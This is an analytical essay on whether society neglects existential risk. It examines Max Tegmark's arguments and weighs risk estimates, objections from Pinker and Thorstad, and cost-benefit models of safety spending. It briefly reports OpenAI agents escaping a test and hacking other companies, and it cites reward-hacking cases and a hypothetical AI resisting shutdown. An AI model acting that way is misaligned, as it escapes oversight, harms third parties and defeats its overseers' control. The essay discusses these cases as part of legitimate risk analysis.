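# Complacency about humanity's future: does society neglect existential risk?

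## What Tegmark claimed

An existential risk is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pathogens, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Philosophers and scientists have studied these dangers as a group since around the turn of the century, and many think the rest of society gives them far too little attention. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this argument to a general audience in a series of essays and interviews in 2013 and 2014. He argued that people take some care to protect their own lives and their children's, but hardly any to ensure the survival of the species.

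Tegmark was already familiar with the subject. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) thank him in the acknowledgements of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an early academic collection on it. But he was a cosmologist by profession, and he wrote about survival the way a physicist writes for newspapers, with vivid comparisons and round numbers. The details matter because several can be checked.

### The essays of 2013 and 2014

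The earliest version is *Life As We Know It*, which the website Edge published in 2013. Edge used to ask scientists and writers one question a year, and that year it asked what people should be worried about. Tegmark compared the Earth to a spaceship crossing cold and barren space, with limited water, food and fuel, and an atmosphere and magnetic field to shield it. A responsible captain's top priorities would include avoiding asteroid collisions, on-board explosions, overheating, losing the ultraviolet shield and using up supplies too early. Tegmark said that the ship has no captain, and estimated that its human crew devotes less than a millionth of its resources to these issues.

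Tegmark uses the image to complain that the crew spends too little on safety and that nobody aboard has the job of looking after the ship. A bigger safety budget would still leave it without a captain. He gave no calculation for the figure of a millionth, which depends heavily on what is counted. "Overheating" is presumably climate change, and the exhaustion of supplies covers a good deal of ordinary water and energy policy. A millionth looks much too low if all of that counts, but if only work aimed at preventing extinction itself counts, one can check the figure against actual budgets.

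Most of the essay concerns AI. Tegmark reasoned that human brains are particles arranged to compute, and that no law of physics forbids arrangements that compute better. He concluded that machines that outperform people at every task are possible. He then borrowed the mathematician Irving Good's 1965 argument that a machine of superhuman intelligence could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge called the resulting runaway process "the singularity". Tegmark thought it might solve most human problems, including mortality, or destroy everything people care about. Experts disagreed about whether it would come within a lifetime and whether to work for it or against it.

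He concluded from that disagreement that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in our lifetime, a reasonable precaution would be to spend at least 1% of GDP (the value of everything an economy produces in a year) on studying the issue and deciding what to do. He ended with his answer to Edge's question: "What we should be worried about is that we're not worried."

Matching one percent with one percent is a rule of thumb. A cost-benefit analysis would multiply the chance of a disaster by the size of the loss, then estimate how much each extra dollar would reduce that expected loss. Tegmark's rule includes only a probability, and oddly it is the chance of a singularity, which he thought might turn out wonderfully, rather than the chance of ruin. Following the rule would also mean spending, on AI alone, about ten thousand times the share that he thought humanity was spending on all existential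 risks combined. None of this shows that 1% is the wrong amount, but someone still needs to do the cost-benefit calculation.

In January 2014 Tegmark published a second essay, "Humanity in Jeopardy", which compares two baby strollers, one priced at $49.99 and the other at $39.99. He says a parent will pay the extra ten dollars for the safer stroller, and complains that humanity does not treat its own future the same way. The comparison is appealing because the sum is small and the choice is familiar, but the parent's decision is easier than a taxpayer's. The parent knows both prices, can find out which stroller is safer, and gets the whole benefit at home. A taxpayer who pays for protection against extinction knows much less and shares the benefit with everyone alive. The comparison also assumes that parents do pay more for safer strollers, which is an empirical question.

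Tegmark's book *Our Mathematical Universe* came out the same month. Most of it defends the idea that physical reality is a mathematical structure, and the last chapter turns to the future of humanity. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit quotes its closing pages in a hostile review, also titled *Our Mathematical Universe* (Woit, 2014). As a remedy, Tegmark proposed new science-advocacy organizations that would use their opponents' marketing and fund-raising tools, including ads, lobbying and focus groups. Woit thought him a poor choice to lead such a campaign because he considered the book's central theory empty and untestable. That is a fair worry about Tegmark as a spokesman, but it doesn't affect his argument about risk, because neither the spaceship nor the strollers depend on parallel universes.

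In March 2014, Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Tegmark for *Max Tegmark on the mathematical universe*. Muehlhauser was then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He asked how to get people past the "absurdity heuristic", the habit of taking a theory to be false because it sounds absurd. Tegmark called the habit dangerous for any species that hopes to avoid extinction. He thought people could unlearn it case by case: films such as *The Day After* had taught them to fear nuclear weapons, and a better film than *Terminator III* could teach them a rational fear of AI. In the meantime, he liked to ask audiences what has become his most quoted line on fame: why have more people heard of Justin Bieber than of Vasili Arkhipov? According to Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), Arkhipov was the Soviet officer who refused to consent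 to the launch of a submarine's nuclear weapon during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The question works well in a lecture, but it is weak evidence because pop stars are better known than nearly everybody, including the people who run vaccination programs that governments fund well. Tegmark did at least act on his complaint. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit he co-founded in 2014 to reduce threats to humanity's future, posthumously gave Arkhipov its first award.

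In May 2014 Tegmark wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for The Independent with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, announced the piece under another title, "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines". The four wrote that if a superior alien civilization sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly reply that the aliens should call when they get here and that the lights will be on, yet this was more or less its response to AI. They found little serious research on the matter outside nonprofits, and named four of these. Tegmark had just helped to found one and advised another.

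### Existential risk and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard meaning in 2002. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore qualify, even with billions of people still alive, and so would a collapse from which civilization never recovered. A global catastrophe, by contrast, kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible.

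In a passage that The New York Review of Books summarizes, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the war with survivors than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because killing the last one percent would also end humanity's whole future. People who give no weight to those who do not yet exist can reject this argument and see extinction as just a somewhat larger global catastrophe.

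The online review *Book Review: The Precipice* makes a similar argument by comparing humanity today with Adam in Eden. Every later human depends on Adam staying alive, so he should avoid needless dangers, and humanity should likewise "do the equivalent of not motorcycling". Tegmark's stroller example appeals to the care people already take, whereas the review appeals to the care they would take if they saw how much depended on them.

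People often disagree about how to classify a particular danger, as Muehlhauser and Tegmark did over nuclear war in the MIRI interview. Muehlhauser doubted that nuclear war could wipe out humanity, and wanted to play it down as a fully existential risk. Tegmark granted that the explosions would not kill everyone. But he feared that the blasts might disable much of the infrastructure and that a nuclear winter might lower summer temperatures by about 20°C over most of North America, Europe and Asia. Harvests might fail, pandemics might spread among the starving, and armed gangs might sweep the planet for food. He said no one had seriously modeled how these effects would interact, so calculations of the surviving food supply did not reassure him.

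He then proposed that something should count as an existential risk if there is reasonable doubt about the claim that it cannot extinguish humanity, even without proof that it will. This puts the burden of proof on the optimist, which is sensible when the stakes are this high and the models this poor. But the bar is very low. A danger with a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity passes the test, and perhaps so does one with a one-in-a-billion chance. The test can therefore help decide which dangers to study, but not how much to spend on each.

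### Later versions, 2015 to 2026

Tegmark's criticism became harsher after 2014. In a paper on computers and nuclear war policy, Tegmark (2015) called humanity's record of risk mitigation "inexcusably pathetic" "from a cosmic perspective", because it endangers billions of years in which life could flourish. In an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution...*, he added a cause besides faulty intuition: regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to restrain it. Medical evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but governments did little about it for decades. Tegmark blamed the tobacco companies' wealth for the delay, saw the same pattern in oil, and thought it had begun in AI.

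Tegmark restated this most fully in April 2023, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for TIME. He imagined that astronomers had found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. In that case, he argued, one would expect a mission to deflect it. Half of AI researchers give AI such odds, he wrote, yet the most influential responses have been denial, mockery and resignation. The statistic is less reliable than he made it sound, because the survey behind it went to 4,271 researchers, of whom 738 replied and 149 estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction.

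In the film *Don't Look Up* (2021), scientists have a workable plan to deflect an asteroid, but it loses out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists and political convenience. The film satirizes the response to climate change, but Tegmark thought it an even better parody of the response to AI. He applied the usual replies to AI risk to the asteroid: there is no asteroid; it won't hit for a long time; mentioning it distracts from more pressing problems; it is inevitable. He attributed some of the resistance to money, because companies fear regulation and researchers fear for their funding. He attributed the rest to ordinary psychology. People find it hard to foresee exponential change or to fear what they have never experienced, and they are prone to the availability heuristic, judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind.

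Tegmark's comparison of AI to an asteroid is imperfect because hardly anyone gains from an asteroid's arrival, while AI makes money and may cure diseases. Tegmark anticipated this objection (some people in the film also want to keep the asteroid because it is valuable) and answered that superintelligence has a huge upside only if its goals match human ones. His case is weaker on the odds of disaster. Astronomers can compute an asteroid's path, but for AI he offers Good's argument and a survey of opinion. A reader can find those unpersuasive without being like someone who refuses to look up at an asteroid.

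By July 2026, Tegmark's favorite comparison for AI regulation was a sandwich shop. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, an interview given just after OpenAI admitted that its experimental agents had broken out of a test and hacked into other companies, he said that a health inspector who finds 18 rats in a New York kitchen can stop the owner from selling sandwiches. But if the owner then announces that he will release superintelligent robots he doesn't know how to control, Tegmark said, the inspector must let him. He wants AI to be proven safe before release, as medicines are. He has also debated the policy analyst Dean Ball on an outright ban, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence: To Ban or Not to Ban?*. In October 2026, according to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026), he asked why people should agree at all to stop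 being in charge of the Earth.

### Three claims in one

Through all these versions Tegmark runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Humanity devotes little money and thought to its own survival.
2. People take more care over dangers to themselves and their children.
3. Society ought to do more.

Budgets and surveys bear on the claim that humanity does little. That claim could be true without being a scandal if the dangers were tiny or nobody knew of a useful way to spend money on them. The comparison with personal care needs evidence on what people spend and put up with to stay safe. Plenty of people smoke, and if people are careless about their own lives too, then neglect of extinction is part of a general failing and the stroller is the wrong picture. The claim that society ought to do more needs an estimate of the risk, some idea of what money can do about it, and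 a view on how much future people count. It could hold even if the comparison fails, because a species of reckless individuals might still have excellent reasons to reduce the risk.

The attention gap is the difference between the money, research and political effort that a danger receives and what its size would justify. Showing that a gap exists requires a count of present effort and an argument about the proper amount. Tegmark attempts both, with a millionth for present effort and 1% for the proper amount. The strollers help explain why a gap should trouble people who already think of themselves as careful.

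### What "attention" means

Tegmark also switches between several kinds of attention. When he wrote that "we're not worried", he meant concern, which is what people report when asked whether a danger worries them. The captain who puts asteroids at the top of the list illustrates priority, which is how high people rank a danger against other issues. The figure of a millionth is about money, the 2014 op-ed is about research, and the sandwich shop example is about law. What he says about Bieber and Arkhipov fits none of these kinds very well.

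A risk can receive one kind of attention without receiving another. A person may tell a pollster that nuclear war is terrifying and then vote on the price of food. A legislature can pass a strict law that costs the treasury almost nothing, and a single rich donor can pay for a research field that the public has never heard of. So a finding about one kind of attention does not necessarily hold for another.

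Tegmark's own account has shifted in this way. In 2013 he said the problem was that nobody worried. In the 2023 profile TIME's *Max Tegmark*, he complained that regulation had moved even more slowly than he expected, while the power of AI had grown faster. More recently, in remarks in TheBlaze's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity*, he said that less than 5% of Americans want a race to superintelligence, and he described to Democracy Now! a growing coalition that runs from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon. If he is right, much of the public now agrees with him on AI, but the law does not yet reflect this. People can oppose a race without ranking the issue above wages or housing, however, and in the same interview he said that the danger is "lost on the broader public" because few people have noticed how far AI has advanced since it became able to talk.

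## How large the risk is and what it would be worth paying to reduce it

The most quoted estimates of existential risk come from *The Precipice*, in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. He gave AI one in ten, engineered pandemics one in thirty, nuclear war and climate change about one in a thousand each, and asteroids one in a million. Nuclear war ranks low because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could eventually rebuild. In an interview the year the book came out, Ord gave full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance over the century, fifty times his figure for a nuclear war that permanently ends humanity's prospects.

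Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that Ord got his figure for AI by multiplying two guesses. He put the chance that AI would reach human level by 2120 at 50%, and the chance of existential catastrophe if it did at 20%. Both are the considered opinion of one well-read person, and Ord himself warned that his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

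### Estimates without a track record

Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction from past cases, as insurers do with fires, because anyone alive to look for past human extinctions will find none. Our survival is still evidence that the natural risk is low. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each of them, the chance of getting this far would have been about one in 500 million, so the natural risk must be much lower than that. Survival is weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, which have existed for only about eighty years. Even if they carried a 50% risk of extinction per century, humanity would have had better than even odds of lasting that long. Engineered pandemics and superhuman AI have even less history to draw on.

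The risk of a global catastrophe is not much easier to estimate than the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and that has never happened either. They rely mostly on other people's estimates, along with near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, extrapolations from smaller disasters, and trends in technology.

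When there is no track record from which to estimate a risk, the usual substitute is to survey many people. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to the most general version of the question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. The sample is much better than the 149 answers behind Tegmark's asteroid essay, but the question set no deadline, and AI researchers have no special training in forecasting AI's effects on the world.

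The mean is three times the median because a minority of very worried researchers pulls it up. Anyone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability, but those who suspect that the 70% answers come from people who are bad at probabilities will prefer the median.

Forecasters with a good record tend to give lower estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people who had predicted political and economic events unusually well in earlier contests. The two groups spent months reading and answering each other's arguments, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive reasoning, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the results in 2023.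 The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

The superforecasters' track record is only a limited reason to side with them, because they earned it on questions that resolved within months or a few years, where the past is a good guide and feedback comes quickly. On the tournament's short-run questions about AI, both groups expected slower progress than occurred, the superforecasters more so. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters on the speed of AI, although AI could arrive early and still be harmless.

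More recent surveys have looked at why experts disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 replies. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because people can overstate a risk that still deserves work. Field found that the least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Some 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry, or whether people who already worry go and learn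 them while those who find them silly don't bother.

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 AI language models the 2023 survey's question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human researchers' answers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers. The models shouldn't be counted as 241 more experts, because they learned from text that includes the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written.

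Estimates of the risk that AI alone causes extinction or something similar range from about 0.4% to 16%, depending on who is asked and how the answers are averaged. Nobody can find out which estimate is right by waiting for a few test cases.

### Pinker's case that the threats are overstated

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks most of these numbers are too high. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that people judge a disaster likely when they can picture it, and that their estimates rise with the number of ways they can imagine things going wrong. On this view, people who spend their careers imagining catastrophes will arrive at high estimates whatever the real danger. Pinker also thinks audiences reward gloom because people who warn of doom sound serious and responsible. History supports him in one respect, since eminent people have long predicted disasters that didn't happen. In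 1960, the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that nuclear bombs would go off within ten years.

He takes the dangers one at a time. On AI, he accuses the pessimists of confusing intelligence with a wish to dominate. Evolution gave humans both, but an engineer can build a problem-solver that has no ambitions of its own. He finds it incoherent to imagine a machine brilliant enough to take over the world and yet so stupid that it misunderstands what its makers asked for. Engineers also test their products and add safeguards, and AI would improve gradually enough for them to notice trouble. On bioterrorism, he argues that very few people combine the skill to make a pandemic with the desire to, and that a germ which is both highly lethal and highly contagious is hard to design. He takes nuclear war more seriously and supports several ways of making it less likely, including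 a promise not to use the weapons first. (He also fears that alarm breeds fatalism, which is a separate point from whether the alarm is justified.)

His point about imagination is a good one, and it applies fairly strongly to estimates like Ord's, which include a one in thirty chance of catastrophe from technologies that nobody has thought of yet. The failed prophecies are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because anyone able to look back on a prediction of human extinction will find that it failed, however dangerous the world was. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors to look back on it, though, so Snow's mistake is some evidence. It shows that he was wrong to be certain, but not that the chance was small. Shulman and Thornley think the accidents, false alarms and crises in a single human lifetime make it reckless to assume less than a 1% chance of nuclear war this century.

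Of Pinker's arguments, the one about AI has held up least well. An AI system could be dangerous without wanting power or misunderstanding its instructions, because developers train it by rewarding certain outputs and it learns whatever gets the reward. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a program that paused a game of Tetris forever so that it would never lose. Other researchers trained a system to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the system kept running to the right. It still played the game competently, but it had learned the wrong goal. A much more capable system with a wrong goal might have reason to behave well in training and to resist being switched off later.

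We also can't rely on engineers to be careful when they are racing each other. Shulman and Thornley point to a winner's curse in which, if several companies are deciding whether a system is safe to release, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release it. The escape of OpenAI agents from their test is evidence against expecting testing to contain the problem. None of this is enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and Pinker could still be right that 10% is far too high, but his reasons for thinking the danger is close to zero are not very good.

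### Thorstad's case that high risk lowers the stakes

Many people who give high estimates of existential risk also think that reducing it is astronomically valuable, because so many future people depend on it. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that, surprisingly, a high estimate of risk is a reason to doubt that reducing it is so valuable.

Ord devised a simple model of the value of humanity's future. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century, which the model assumes stays the same forever. Adding up the value of every century humanity might reach, weighted by the chance of reaching it, gives the future an expected value of *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is therefore worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

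Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century goes up by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, the value of this century plus everything that might follow it. The gain is the product of the two, which is *fv* because *r* cancels out. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a risk of 2%. Halving the higher risk raises the chance of survival more, but humanity would probably be wiped out a few centuries later anyway. The gain can never exceed the value of one century, which is large but far from astronomical.

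Thorstad then makes the assumptions more favorable to reducing risk. Future centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people will be alive and they will live better. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in units of the present century's value. The two growth cases come from Thorstad.

| How the value of a century changes | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
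|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 50 |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |

Growth makes survival more valuable, but far more so if the risk is low than if it is high. If the risk starts at 20% per century, even an action that somehow cut it by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of the value of one century.

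The best reply is that the risk will not stay at 20%. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilization passes through a "time of perils" after it invents the means to destroy itself and before it learns to control them. If humanity is in such a period now and the risk falls afterwards, surviving it would give humanity a very long future. In Thorstad's formula, if the risk is 20% for two centuries and then falls permanently to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. But if the dangerous period lasts for 20 centuries, the gain drops to 0.4 centuries, because humanity is unlikely to survive the other 19.

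So the astronomical case holds only if the risk is high for a short time and very low afterwards. Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for this, and doubts that greater wisdom, greater wealth or settlements in space would reduce the risk. His opponents can answer that there isn't much evidence for a constant 20% risk either, and that even a modest chance of lasting safety would add a great deal to the expected value. The argument then depends on how likely lasting safety is, which is about as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

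Thorstad's argument applies only to the value of later centuries, and he grants that reducing the risk may be worthwhile for ordinary reasons. For people already alive, a higher risk makes protection more valuable, because halving a 20% risk saves ten times as many of them as halving a 2% risk. Someone who cares only about the present generation can therefore accept Thorstad's argument and still worry about the risk.

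### What people pay for their own safety

Governments already decide how much to spend on saving people who are alive now by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a group of people will pay to avoid one expected death among them. If 100,000 people each face a one in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, on average one of them will die. If each would pay $142 to remove the hazard, the group would pay $14.2 million to save one life, without knowing whose, and that amount is the group's value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay to reduce a small risk, not what any particular person is worth or what anyone would accept in exchange for their own life.

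Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by surveying people or by looking at what they spend on bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, and how much extra employers must pay them to do dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mostly on wage data, while European ones tend to rely on surveys. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

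Tegmark's comparison requires a dollar value for the care people take over their own lives, and the figure of $14.2 million per life provides one. At that value, paying an extra ten dollars for his safer stroller is worthwhile if it lowers the child's chance of dying by about one in 1.4 million. One can then ask whether society would pay for protection against extinction at the same rate.

In a population of 340 million, a 1% risk that everyone in the United States dies amounts to 3.4 million expected deaths. At $14.2 million per death, removing that risk would be worth about $48 trillion. That is about one and a half times US annual GDP, which was running at $31.5 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Q4 2025 GDP Update* (2026). The estimate leaves out the other 96% of humanity and everyone who might be born later.

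A sum larger than a year's GDP can be reasonable because it would protect the rest of people's lives, which is about forty years for the average American. Similarly, a household can sensibly buy a house that costs more than it earns in a year. But economists measure the value of a statistical life from very small risks, often around one in 10,000, and this calculation applies it to a 1% risk, which is a hundred times larger. At the same rate, each person would have to pay $142,000 to remove that risk, and many people don't have that much. Their willingness to pay must level off at some point, so $48 trillion is probably more than Americans would actually pay to protect only themselves.

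The bigger problem is that $48 trillion is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, and no available program would do that. How much a given program is worth depends on how much of the risk it removes.

| Share of the 1% risk removed | Value to Americans now alive | Compared with one year's US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $48 trillion | 153% |
| A tenth | $4.8 trillion | 15% |
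| A hundredth | $480 billion | 1.5% |
| A thousandth | $48 billion | 0.15% |

One percent of GDP is about $315 billion. Spending that much for one year breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 1/150, which would bring a 1% risk down to 0.993%. Spending it every year for ten years breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 1/15. No one could observe a fall from 1% to 0.993%, so even if these targets sound easy, no one could tell a program that achieved that fall from one that achieved nothing.

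### Shulman and Thornley's program

Shulman and Thornley do this calculation for an actual list of measures to show that the case for spending more doesn't depend on longtermism, which they think would justify too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government ought to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. For example, it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. No democracy would accept this. Cost-benefit analysis also supports spending more, but only while the benefits exceed the costs.

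They combine Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war into a 17% risk of global catastrophe over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. They define a catastrophe as killing at least five billion people, out of a population of fewer than nine billion, so an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. This estimate depends on Ord's numbers and on the simplifying assumption that the risk is spread evenly. They admit that the risk might be lower in this decade than in later ones.

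Their program includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, and a network for detecting new pathogens in wastewater. To lower nuclear risk, they propose, among other things, taking US land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. They would also fund research on AI safety and governance. The program would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion.

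They then assume that the package would lower the decade's risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. To be cautious, they use the lowest official value of a life at the time, $7 million, which puts the benefit at $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% a year, as though all the costs came at the start and all the benefits at the end, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. The benefits comfortably exceed the costs. Under more favorable assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

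The case for the program depends almost entirely on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk, which no measurement supports. The reader is asked to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence and to agree that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This seems plausible, but no other support is given. The cautious version of the case has some margin for error, since the program would still break even, counting only people now alive, if it reduced the risk by about 0.08 points. But if the true risk were a tenth of what is assumed, the program would have to remove about 40% of it to break even, which is a lot to expect from wastewater monitoring and a few treaties.

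The pandemic measures have firmer support because there is a historical frequency from which to estimate the risk. They account for over nine-tenths of the cost, and one can justify them without mentioning extinction. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics of that severity come about once a century, so the annual risk is around 1%. Shulman and Thornley calculate that lowering it to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures cost. The nuclear and AI measures rest on less reliable estimates, but they would cost no more than $10 billion each for the decade.

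### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks how much people should give up now to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone in about ten years. He begins with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those it infected. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, which lost them nearly 4% of GDP. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount, but the response suggests that a society can accept large costs to avoid deaths on that scale. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as big.

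In his model a typical person divides income between consumption and spending on safety. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. Without any spending the probability of extinction is δ₀. Spending an amount *x* on safety lowers it to

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here φ is the share of the risk that spending could ever remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes it. Because the function is exponential, each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. A person should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the risk by an amount worth exactly one dollar of lost consumption.

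In his baseline case, Jones assumes that the risk at the end of ten years is 1%, that money could remove at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, he finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% and 23.2% if it is 2%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

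Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in about a third, where the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact number but "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

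The size of these results seems mistaken when the baseline is checked with simple arithmetic. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to more than a year and a half of output, or about $134,000 per person. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, so no ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend spending $134,000 on it.

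The model appears to treat time inconsistently. It includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the sacrifice from only one. Correcting this factor of ten reduces the baseline recommendation to zero, because even the first dollars spent cost more than the benefit is worth. On Jones's assumptions, spending 1% of one year's GDP costs about $850 per person and lowers the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is worth about $350. The simulations use the same equations, so their average of 8.1% is also too high.

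His simpler calculation still holds. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over ten or twenty years, that is between 5% and 12% of annual income. This is an upper limit because it assumes the spending eliminates the entire risk.

Spending on AI safety may still be worthwhile under the corrected baseline. Jones had no data on how well the money works and assumed, very pessimistically, that removing a quarter of the total risk takes a whole year's output. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion, a little over 1% of one year's GDP, removes about 5% of the risk they study. On Jones's assumptions, the same money removes less than half of one percent. This difference, a factor of about twelve, is enough on its own to decide whether to spend. The two estimates cover different packages of measures, and the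 cheapest measures against a danger that few people have worked on may be far better value than the average, which is a reason to expect the first few billion dollars to do more than Jones's curve allows.

### One percent for one percent

These figures let us test Tegmark's rule of spending 1% of GDP on a 1% chance of a singularity. If he had meant a 1% chance of extinction, ten years of such spending would break even if it removed about 6.5% of the risk, using the current official value of life and no discounting. On Jones's baseline assumptions it would remove 3.3%, about half of what is needed. On anything like Shulman and Thornley's assumptions it would easily break even. The rule is therefore defensible if safety work is reasonably effective, but the arithmetic gives no reason for the two percentages to match. A 1% risk could justify spending far more than 1% of GDP if the work were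 very effective, or nothing if it had no effect.

The rule does worse for a singularity. If we use Ord's guess that human-level AI would bring a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, a 1% chance of a singularity means a 0.2% chance of disaster. The same ten years of spending would have to remove about a third of that risk, which is much harder to believe. But few people who follow AI would now put the chance of machines that outperform humans as low as 1%. If we take the AI researchers' median of 5% as the chance of extinction itself, the spending would have to remove only about 1.3% of the risk. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would have to remove about 17%.

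How much to spend also depends on what the money would buy. Shulman and Thornley take the danger from AI very seriously, and they allow up to $10 billion over a decade for AI safety and governance. Tegmark's rule would provide more than $300 billion every year in the United States alone. Research could not absorb nearly that much at first, because too few people know how to do it. But funding research is only one way to improve safety. If a government made companies prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, the main cost would come from delays to cures and cheaper goods. That cost could plausibly reach 1% of GDP without appearing in any budget.

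## What the world spends on preventing its own extinction

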